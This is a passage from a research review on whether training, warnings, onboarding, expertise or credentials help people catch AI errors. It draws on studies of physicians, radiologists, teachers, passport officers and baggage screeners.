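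Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for untrained pupils. They also accepted slightly fewer of the complete prompts (74.4% against 79.2%), a difference that was not significant. When they accepted an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, about twice as often as untrained pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct. Their final answers averaged 11.4 marks out of 20, compared with 10.3 for untrained pupils.

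The evidence for these gains is weaker than a randomised trial would provide. The timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, and nobody had measured the pupils' ability in science beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, so the trained group may have lost some of its less diligent members. Clerc and colleagues also found no significant improvement in how well pupils told complete prompts from incomplete ones overall. They suspect that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on doubts they already had, for instance by asking another question. That would still help oversight, because overseers have to act on the problems they notice to prevent harm.

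Pupils' questionnaire ratings of their own attitudes to AI, and of how well they monitored their own thinking, had almost no relation to their marks. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that people who did a role-playing exercise scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group. They did not score significantly higher on recognising AI persuasion, the subject of the study.

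### Physicians with 20 hours of training

Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) studied people with much more training and expertise. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and is reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

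Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other 22 received unaltered recommendations.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, citing evidence for and against each one, their final diagnosis, and sensible next steps. They could lose points for poor reasoning even if they named the right disease.

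Physicians who received sound advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those who received some wrong advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physician's first-choice diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (interval 10.0 to 26.6).

The harm in the affected cases was probably larger than 14 points. If the averages cover all six cases and the wrong advice did no harm outside the three it concerned, the loss in those three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The other 30% could hardly have been misled by its advice, so including them lowers the average loss.

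But automation bias may not explain the whole gap. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, which would have helped them. A physician who spotted all three errors would still have had to solve those cases without useful help from ChatGPT, and might have scored lower just for that reason. The trial would have needed a third group, working without AI, to separate the harm of bad advice from the lack of good advice.

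The trial also can't show whether the course worked, because physicians in both groups had taken it. It shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. But we can't tell from the trial whether untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, in which case the course halved the loss, or 14, in which case it had no effect.

An earlier trial by the same group has the same limit, because every participant was trained. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians worked through up to six cases using conventional resources, with or without GPT-4o. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specified at least 10 hours of training for each participant, and LUMS says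 they received 20. The 27.5 points therefore measure the value of access to GPT-4o for trained physicians. Both the trial's abstract and the university's announcement stress the need for training, which may well be right, but the trial didn't test it.

GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases, though, and Qazi said these involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed. The physicians therefore had useful knowledge to add, but in other cases they either failed to get the model's best answers or didn't follow its good advice. A course that only made them more sceptical might have led them to follow good advice even less often.

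*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant benefit from giving physicians access to a language model. Physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it. Training may not explain why the result in Pakistan was different. Physicians in the Pakistani trial scored only 42.6% without the model, so they had far more room to improve. The trials also used different physicians, and randomisation within each trial does not make the two comparable.

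The Lahore group has continued to recruit only trained physicians. In its 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, showing accuracy ratings beside each recommendation raised their scores by 7.6 points, so the course had left room for improvement.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, offered 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot improved the accuracy of 65 students and worsened that of 26. Both groups rated its influence higher than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so students could not tell from how influenced they felt whether the chatbot had helped or hurt. Because there was no comparison group without the lecture, the study can't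 show whether the lecture protected anyone.

### Warnings about automation bias

Aviation psychologists began testing warnings long before chatbots existed. *Does automation bias decision making*, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, found both forms of automation bias in people using an imperfect automated aid. They made commission errors when they followed its wrong advice and omission errors when they missed events it failed to report. *Black Box Warning*, a later article on chatbots in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka's explanation that automated cues seem to make people put less effort into looking for other information.

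In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested whether teaching students about automation bias would reduce their errors on a simulated flight task, which they did alone or in pairs. Students who had learned about the bias and the errors it causes made fewer commission errors (following wrong automated advice), but just as many omission errors (missing problems the automation didn't flag). The following year, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar experiment with professional aircrews. They found no effect from the training, or from on-screen prompts to verify what the automation reported.

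One plausible reason the warning helped the students with only one kind of error is that wrong advice gives people something to check. When the aid gives no advice, nothing reminds them of the warning. A radiologist who has learned about automation bias might double-check every haemorrhage alert but still pass quickly over a scan the tool marked as clear.

More recent experiments show that even a single sentence can have an effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 university students to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue. A sample was positive if it contained more dark cells than light ones, or the reverse, depending on the version of the task. Students had to show that they could apply this rule before they began. An AI then labelled 60 samples for them and got 10 wrong, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

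Before starting, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest got no information about its accuracy. On the 10 samples that the AI mislabelled, the groups' error rates were 13%, 20% and 29% respectively. On the other 50 samples, all three groups made very few mistakes. The warning about errors seems to have improved detection without making students reject much good advice.

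The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. The clearest difference was between the group told about the 20% error rate and the group told nothing, and it was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. The difference between hearing "20% wrong" and "80% correct" could have been due to chance. When the students later worked without the AI, those who had received no information misclassified 19% of the samples that the AI used to get wrong, compared with 7% for those warned about errors, but this difference was also not significant.

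In a second experiment, Vicente and Matute found that a general warning about possible errors and biases also made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. A third experiment added a group that classified the samples without any AI. People who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than this group, so the warning reduced the harm from bad advice but did not eliminate it.

The students who had received no information gave the best estimate of how often the AI was wrong. On average they put its error rate at 22%, against a true figure of 17%, while the groups told "20% wrong" and "80% correct" guessed 27% and 35%. Yet the uninformed students followed its wrong advice most often. People can evidently know roughly how often a system fails without recognising a failure when it happens.

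### Practice with a system that fails

In Volvo's test-track experiment, some drivers hit the obstacle because half an hour of flawless driving by the car had led them to expect it to brake. Failure practice is meant to prevent that expectation by letting trainees see the automation fail before they depend on it.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 by asking 24 people to manage a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants could call up readings from the system to check a diagnosis before acting on it. During training, one group saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the other was only told that this could happen.

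The group that had experienced failures checked significantly more of the relevant readings afterwards, though still not all the ones they needed to. Failure practice therefore reduced complacency, meaning insufficient checking. The experiment did not establish that it also reduced commission errors, in which people acted on a wrong diagnosis. Those errors were associated with especially poor checking, so better checking might prevent some of them. But not everyone who checked too little made such an error, and 24 people are too few to detect anything but a very large reduction in a rare mistake.

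People may not learn the same lesson from failures during ordinary work. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, students who had no information about the AI's accuracy saw five wrong recommendations in the first half of the AI-assisted task, then followed wrong advice more often in the second half. The researchers had made sure the AI was correct on at least the first ten samples, so that students would not start with a bad impression of it. Other experiments that Vicente and Matute review found that people follow an AI less if they see it fail at the start. Bahner's participants experienced the failures in training, before they had any reason to rely on the aid.

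Early failures can also make people distrust a system that is usually right. If half of the practice cases contain errors but only one in fifty does at work, trainees may learn to expect far too many errors. Trainers could reduce this risk by telling trainees the true error rate and including plenty of correct outputs. These experiments did not test what mix of right and wrong outputs works best, or how long the benefit lasts.

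A pilot lesson described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute tried something similar with ChatGPT. The 30 high school students explored the chatbot's limitations by using it themselves, which is closer to failure practice than the screenshots in Puppart and Aru's text.

### Teaching people when to rely on a particular model

General courses don't teach overseers which of a system's outputs need the most attention. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends user education but notes that a benchmark score of 85% may mean little to an ordinary user. It suggests giving people simple reports on how a model is likely to behave. Onboarding goes further by teaching them to recognise when the model is better or worse than they are.

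In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a training course automatically. The task was to decide whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. They first recorded how 25 people performed alone and with an AI. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar photographs for which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group.

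Each short lesson covered one group of photographs. The trainee judged one photograph with the AI's advice and learned whether they and the AI had been right. The trainee then saw a description of the group, other examples from it, how well people and the AI did on it, and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI. At the end, trainees repeated any lesson they got wrong.

In the main experiment, each condition had 50 participants, who each judged 20 photographs. People who used the AI without the lessons were right 77.2% of the time, slightly less often than people working alone (78.5%) or the AI alone (79.0%). Those who had taken the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, a significant improvement over the untrained group, or about one more correct answer in 20. They also decided faster, averaging 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8.

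Everyone, including the untrained group, had seen a card showing how accurate the AI and people in general were, and on which kinds of photograph the AI did better or worse. The 5.4-point gain is therefore what the lessons added to this information. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the algorithm, because people given simpler lessons, with feedback but no descriptions of the groups of photographs, reached 80.4%, which was not a significant improvement over no lessons.

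The lessons did not help on a second task, in which Mozannar and colleagues asked people to answer multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with advice from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Participants were right 75.0% of the time without the lessons and 74.4% with them. The model alone was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 52.8% for people alone, so participants had little chance of knowing when to overrule it. Each of its answers also came with a one-sentence explanation and sometimes a statement that it was unsure, from which participants may already have learned much of what the lessons were meant to teach.

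In the group's earlier version of the method, from 2022, trainees had to work out the AI's weaknesses themselves. Only half described them correctly, and those who did performed significantly better. This suggests that knowing the AI's weaknesses helps, but people who are good at spotting patterns might have done better anyway. The 2023 experiment is stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned to take the lessons.

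A short notice about an AI's known weakness may also help. Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that people followed an AI's wrong advice less often after reading that it did worse on data unlike its training examples. Such a notice is a simple form of onboarding, since it gives people a reason to doubt some outputs more than others.

These results seem to conflict with DeGuzman and Donmez's driving experiment, in which drivers who had learned about their car's limits took over more slowly than untrained drivers. In Mozannar's lessons, people practised on examples and got immediate feedback, which may make a rule quicker to apply than a list of limitations. The stakes in Mozannar's study were also much lower, and nobody had to notice a problem while the AI was in control. Onboarding lessons may also need replacing when the developer updates the model, because its weak spots may change.

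### Better detection or blanket distrust?

Training can raise the detection rate just by making people more suspicious, as in the example of the radiologist's course. If it widens the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate, people are getting better at telling the AI's errors from its correct answers. The table shows both rates, without and with the training or warning, for the studies that reported them.

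| Study | Wrong or poor items rejected | Correct or good items rejected | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru: ChatGPT's answers | 44% to 51% | 19% to 37% | 25 to 14 |
| Clerc and colleagues: suggested prompts | 33% to 49% | 21% to 26% | 12 to 23 |
| Vicente and Matute: AI labels, no information against "20% wrong" | 71% to 87% | 1% to 2% | 70 to 85 |

The short text on ChatGPT seems to have caused blanket distrust, while the workshop and the warning seem more likely to have improved judgement. The changes in the gap are only rough estimates, and the workshop figures concern prompts rather than AI errors. Like training, interface changes can alter how often people follow the AI without changing how well they tell correct advice from incorrect advice, as happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026).

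On the traffic-light task, participants who received onboarding chose to use the AI's answer for 25.5% of the photographs, compared with 16.5% in the untrained group, and were right more often. A general distrust of the AI therefore can't explain their improvement. The physicians' trial reported only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the 20-hour course made physicians reject good advice as well as bad.

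False alarms matter more when the AI is usually right. Half of ChatGPT's answers in Puppart and Aru's trial were wrong, which is far more than an employer would tolerate. Suppose instead that an AI gets 10 outputs in 100 wrong, and that overseers behave like the students in the trial. Without the training text, they would miss 5.6 of the 10 errors and reject 17 of the 90 correct outputs. With it, they would miss 4.9 errors and reject 33 correct outputs. Trained overseers would therefore catch less than one more error for every 16 extra false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, but few organisations could justify rechecking so much correct work to catch so few extra errors.

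The same AI would give a much better result with the students from the tissue experiment. The warning would reduce the number of errors they miss from 2.9 to 1.3, and they would still reject only one or two correct outputs, compared with about one without the warning.

The most likely explanation for the contrast is how easily people could check the AI's answers. Anyone could see whether a sample had more dark cells than light ones, so a student who became suspicious only had to look again. The maths puzzles took effort to solve, and most students who rejected a wrong answer could not find the right one. Suspicion is useful to an overseer who can independently check whether the output is correct.

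Teaching people the underlying task could help more than teaching them about AI. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested task training on laypeople who had to tell fake reviews from genuine ones. The researchers turned patterns that a machine-learning model had learned for spotting fake reviews into tutorials with written guidelines, worked examples or both. A control group got no training. The tutorials improved people's performance, including when they judged reviews without the model's help. The experiment did not measure whether the training would also help people catch more of a model's mistakes. Because they learned the patterns from a model, they may also have learned to miss what it misses.

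## Do experts and credential holders catch more AI errors?

If courses do little to improve overseers, employers can still try to hire people who are already good at catching AI errors. A credential helps identify them only if its holders catch more errors than other applicants. Current certificates do not cover supervising any particular AI system, so the closest evidence comes from studies that compare people by experience, occupation or professional qualification.

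### Experienced doctors and wrong advice

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast scan looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each scan and presented it as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
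|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time.

The table also shows that the most experienced radiologists were much better than the least experienced at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, not just more suspicious of the AI. Radiologists who answered incorrectly after correct advice must have rejected it, so the false alarm rate was about 20% in the least experienced group and 18% in the most experienced. Those who answered correctly after incorrect advice must have caught the error, so the detection rates were at least 20% and 46%, respectively. The least experienced radiologists therefore contradicted the AI when it was right about as often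 as they corrected it when it was wrong.

The most experienced group had only five radiologists, though. The figures also compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of each drop may reflect the loss of useful help, as in the trials of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, treats results from simulated reading experiments like this one as signals that need further testing.

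A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. The AI gave false alerts on some scans. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

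Experts can also reject good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* examined how doctors used AI to assess Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis when the AI's suggestion was also correct, and less likely to fix a mistake after correct advice. The statistical evidence for both differences was fairly weak (p = 0.042).

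The wider literature is mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, 34 of which looked at expertise. AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two. Two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow incorrect AI advice. Most of the others did not examine this, so the small number is not evidence against such an effect. The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, so it leaves out both the mammogram and the aneurysm experiments.

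"Expert" meant different things across these studies, usually more years in practice or a higher level of medical training. Knowledge of AI was less useful. In the few studies that measured it, such knowledge either made no difference to performance or was associated with worse decisions. If that pattern holds, a certificate in AI literacy would be a poor way to choose between two radiologists.

### Who works well with AI?

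*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. For each of 15 possible findings, the AI gave a probability and the radiologist then gave their own. The researchers measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

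The AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from a 1.4-point reduction in average error to a 1.3-point increase. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor having used AI tools before reliably predicted who would benefit. The researchers also combined all three characteristics to predict which radiologists would gain more. Error fell by 0.07 points in the group expected to gain more and by 0.09 points in the group expected to gain less.

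The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the mammogram experiment. Dratsch and colleagues made the AI wrong in 30% of the main cases and analysed those cases separately. Yu and colleagues measured the average benefit of an AI that was usually close to the reference answer. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by almost 17 points. But the radiologists made about 475 judgements with the accurate predictions for every judgement they made with the very inaccurate ones, so experienced radiologists could have been much better at resisting the worst errors without changing their average benefit much.

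Radiologists who read X-rays more accurately on their own also read them more accurately with AI. The September 2026 meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* offers some support for this. It found no clear difference between junior and senior doctors using AI at first, but the junior doctors were less accurate after adjusting for scan type. A hospital that wants accurate AI-assisted readings should therefore look first for doctors who read scans accurately on their own, whether or not they have worked with AI.

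Yu and colleagues also showed that an evaluator could easily conclude, wrongly, that the weakest radiologists benefit most from AI by using the same X-rays to measure their unaided skill and their benefit. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used separate X-rays for the two measurements. Some radiologists had scored badly on the first set partly through bad luck, and were unlikely to be as unlucky again.

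Regression to the mean can make a useless course look successful. If an employer tests 100 overseers, sends the 20 with the lowest scores on a course and tests them again, their average will probably rise even if they learned nothing. A fair evaluation would send only some of those 20, chosen at random, and retest all 20.

### When professionals check an AI in their own field

Teachers grade students' work for a living, so they should be well placed to notice a wrong grade. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review an exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The 5 was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the fair grade was 2.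 The researchers randomly chose which version each teacher saw and whether to attribute the 5 to a colleague or an AI system.

When teachers were shown a 5, which was too harsh, their own grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought the 5 came from a colleague and 1.6 points if they thought it came from AI, a difference of about 14%. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the distance from the fair grade was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger with the AI label. When the grade shown was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

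Teachers also did poorly at correcting grades attributed to a colleague. The suggested grade was always three points off, and on average they removed only about half of the error when the grade was too harsh and a little over a third when it was too lenient. Some of the undercorrection may have been deliberate, since several teachers commented that a fair grade should reflect illness, learning difficulties or a student's home life. The exercise also had no consequences for a real student. Still, the teachers had a checklist that made the errors easy to see, and most overseers won't have one like it.

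Goulas and colleagues found the extra deference to AI among teachers with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44 points) and among those who rated their own technological skills highly (0.49 points). The effect was small and not statistically significant for teachers with only a bachelor's degree or lower self-rated skills. Years of teaching made no clear difference. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the experiment does not establish that better-qualified teachers are worse at checking AI. But it gives employers no reason to prefer applicants who have an advanced degree or say they are good with technology.

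Doctors had trouble with a different kind of AI error. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 doctors to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The doctors chose whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

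The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups (70 minus 20). Their average rating was 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

The doctors' own choices limited the evidence they saw. A typical doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only three for seeing what happened without the drug. In the other group, the doctor treated about 17 and left 13 untreated, which allowed a much better comparison, and the average rating was almost exactly right.

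But lack of evidence cannot explain the results of the second experiment, in which 118 other doctors tested a drug that had no effect. In both groups of patients, 70% recovered whether or not they took it. The average doctor treated about 11 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, so about 8 of the treated patients and 13 of the untreated ones would have recovered. These similar recovery rates were enough to suggest that the drug was useless, yet the doctors rated its effectiveness at 47 for the "barely sensitive" patients and 68 for the others.

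Vinas and colleagues had found the same two mistakes in 2025 among anonymous internet users. The experiments did not test doctors and laypeople side by side, so they cannot show whether the doctors were slightly better or worse, but they do show that a medical degree did not prevent the mistakes.

The doctors' behaviour was partly reasonable. Medical training teaches them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody had told them whether this one had been tested. Their medical knowledge couldn't help them with an invented disease. To discover that the labels were wrong, they had to compare recovery rates, which is a research skill. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors with research training might do better, but they did not test this. A professional qualification seems most likely to help overseers when the profession's skills are the ones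 needed to spot the AI's errors, as they were with the mammograms.

### Selecting people or training them

Face recognition offers the clearest evidence on whether it is better to select able people or to train them. When someone applies for a passport, software can compare their photograph with millions of existing ones and show an officer the most similar faces. The officer then decides whether any of them is the applicant under another name. Because fraud is rare, most of the faces belong to other people, so the officer mainly has to reject the software's suggestions without missing the occasional real match.

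*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that Australian passport officers were no better than students at matching faces. When officers compared a photograph with a person standing in front of them, they accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to experience or training.

A year later, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested officers on lists produced by the kind of software they used at work. Each list showed eight faces, and half of the lists included the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or say that there was no match. Two kinds of staff took part. Reviewers had received a little training and checked about 60 such lists a day while processing applications. Examiners were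 specialists who investigated suspected fraud and had much more training in comparing faces.

In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) later gave the same test to seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces. The researchers had chosen them for their results on a different face-matching test and their own reports of this ability.

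| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and other untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport reviewers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Super-recognisers | 7 | 76% |

Always answering "no match" would have scored 50%, more than the average reviewer, but caught no fraudulent applications. The task is harder in one respect outside the experiment, because real matches are so rare that officers may stop expecting them.

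How well a job title predicts a person's score depends on the spread of scores as well as the averages. Individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reviewer would beat a randomly chosen untrained person about 51% of the time, and a randomly chosen examiner would do so about 84% of the time. The title of reviewer was therefore almost useless as a credential for this task, but the title of examiner was quite informative, although only seven examiners took part.

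White and colleagues could not tell why the examiners were better. The examiners had more training, worked alongside other specialists and got feedback on their decisions. The passport office had not formally selected them for their ability, but people who were good at the work may have been more likely to stay in it. Years in the job did not predict accuracy in either group.

Formal courses are probably not the main reason. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, examined 11 courses for police, passport and border staff, and tested four of them. In the agencies that used these four, attendance qualified people to make important identification decisions. Two were one-hour online courses, and 60 students who took them improved no more than 30 who took a workplace safety course. A half-day in-person course did not improve the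 accuracy of 204 Australian government staff either, but 93% of them believed it had.

Staff who feel more capable after an ineffective course may be less likely to ask for a second opinion. Employers also cannot use staff satisfaction with a course to judge whether it worked.

The fourth course lasted three days and taught British police staff to compare faces feature by feature, as examiners do. The 32 trainees improved on a standard test with good photographs, but not on a test based on real casework, which included poor-quality images and was the closest to the work they were training for. After training, they got 72% of its comparisons right, while a comparison group of students who had taken other courses got 71%.

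Towler and colleagues did not test the longer training and mentoring that examiners receive, which may well be effective. Only the short courses seem to do so little, but an organisation that had to certify thousands of overseers quickly would probably choose that type of course.

The super-recognisers in the 2023 study performed as well as the examiners without any of this training, and selecting them took only a few tests. *Selecting police super-recognisers*, also from 2023, confirms that people chosen by online tests matched professional examiners on later laboratory tests. The later tests used new material, which shows that these people had not simply been lucky the first time.

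However, groups with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors. Towler and colleagues also gave 37 super-recognisers and 16 examiners a proficiency test used by forensic laboratories, with 20 difficult pairs of photographs. Super-recognisers scored 88% and examiners 91%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while untrained people scored 76%. Super-recognisers reported spending about an hour on the test, and examiners reported spending almost nine hours.

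When super-recognisers made mistakes, they often said with great confidence that two different people were the same person. The examiners never did this, and sometimes answered that the evidence was inconclusive. In a criminal investigation, a confident false match could help convict an innocent person. Super-recognisers may therefore be better suited to searching long lists quickly, and examiners to giving evidence in court. The examiners may have learned this caution in training, in which case an employer who relied only on natural ability would miss out on it.

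### Do occupational credentials predict performance?

Teachers were being certified long before anyone supervised AI. In *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?*, Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008) used six years of records from New York City's public schools to see how recently hired teachers affected their students' test results. On average, whether a teacher was certified when they started made little difference. Teachers with the same certification and experience showed large and lasting differences in their effect on results.

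Kane and colleagues concluded that a teacher's results in the first two years predicted later performance better than certification did. Similarly, the measured accuracy of passport staff varied far more than their job titles or years of service would suggest. The drawback of relying on early results is that children have to spend two years with a new teacher before the school knows how good that teacher is. An employer could partly avoid this problem with AI overseers by testing them on seeded errors before they handle real cases.

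Medicine provides a better example of a useful exam. American doctors who specialise in internal medicine can take a certification exam after residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors' scores with how their hospital patients later fared. The study covered nearly 7,000 newly trained doctors and half a million hospital stays, according to the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) in *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). ABIM runs the exam, so it has an interest in the result.

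Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days and 9.3% less likely to be readmitted than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, according to a summary of the paper. The reduction in deaths within 30 days was smaller, at 3.5%. If 40 in every 1,000 patients died within a week under the lowest-scoring doctors, an 8% reduction would mean about three fewer deaths per 1,000, which is a large difference across a health system even though it is small for any one doctor.

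The study was not randomised, so high scorers may have worked in better hospitals or treated patients who were less ill, in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. Its comparison of high and low scorers is evidence that the score is informative, but an employer who sees only a pass on a certificate would miss most of that information.

Gray and colleagues found no such link for the ratings that supervisors gave the same doctors at the end of their residency, even though the supervisors had worked with them for years and the exam was a single written test. But ACGME (2025), the body that accredits American residency programmes, reports that doctors with higher ratings for professionalism and communication later received better reviews from patients. Supervisors may be better at judging how doctors treat people than whether their diagnoses are right. An employer who relies on managers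 to vouch for AI overseers could likewise choose people who are pleasant and conscientious but miss errors.

The medical exam predicts outcomes better than teacher certification does, perhaps because it tests knowledge that doctors use with every patient. However, it does not test whether doctors can recognise bad advice from an AI.

Even a good exam can influence only the part of the outcome that depends on the individual. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a 2025 study of American medical licensing exams, estimated that differences between doctors accounted for 5% of the variation in patients' risk of dying, and differences between hospitals for 12%.

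## In which monitoring jobs have training and certification worked?

Airport baggage screening provides some of the best evidence that training can improve people's monitoring. Screeners have a few seconds to decide whether an X-ray image of a bag shows anything dangerous. Many objects look different in an X-ray than in real life, and bombs are extremely rare at checkpoints, so screeners can't learn to recognise one just by doing the job. International rules therefore require them to train before they start and at intervals afterwards, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*.

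### Practising on images of weapons

X-Ray Tutor, a training program that several research teams have studied, inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. Trainees have 15 seconds to judge whether a bag is safe, according to *Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners* (Michel, de Ruiter and colleagues, 2007). They then find out whether they were right and can look at a photograph of any weapon they missed. The first bags are tidy, with weapons shown from familiar angles. As a trainee improves, the program rotates the weapons, covers them with other objects and uses more cluttered bags. A 20-minute session covers 150 to 300 images.

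A separate test measures progress using 256 images of 128 bags, each shown once with a gun, knife, bomb or other banned item and once without. CASRA, the Zurich research centre that supplies X-Ray Tutor, also supplies tests of this type for certifying screeners, according to its *News & Newsletter*.

The score, called d′ ("d-prime"), is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A screener who stops 60% of the bags with weapons and 10% of the harmless ones scores about 1.5. If the hit rate rises to 80% and the false alarm rate stays the same, the score rises to 2.1. But a screener who stops 80% of the bags with weapons and 24% of the harmless ones still scores about 1.5, because they have only become more suspicious.

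Michel and colleagues followed 97 screeners at a European airport for about eight months. The screeners practised once a week on average, and their test scores rose substantially, especially for bombs, mostly because they found more weapons. They also found them faster. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from taking the same test three times.

Experiments at two mid-sized European airports make that explanation unlikely. There, 181 screeners practised with X-Ray Tutor and 191 used one of two conventional programs, which had fewer images and did not adapt to the trainee. Everyone was supposed to practise about 20 minutes a week, and the groups had similar scores at the start. After three months, X-Ray Tutor users were ahead by slightly more than one standard deviation at both airports, so the average user scored higher than about 85% of the comparison group.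 After six months, users of one conventional program had not improved, and users of the other had improved only a little.

At first, the screeners were much worse at finding bombs than guns. After six months with X-Ray Tutor, they found both about equally well.

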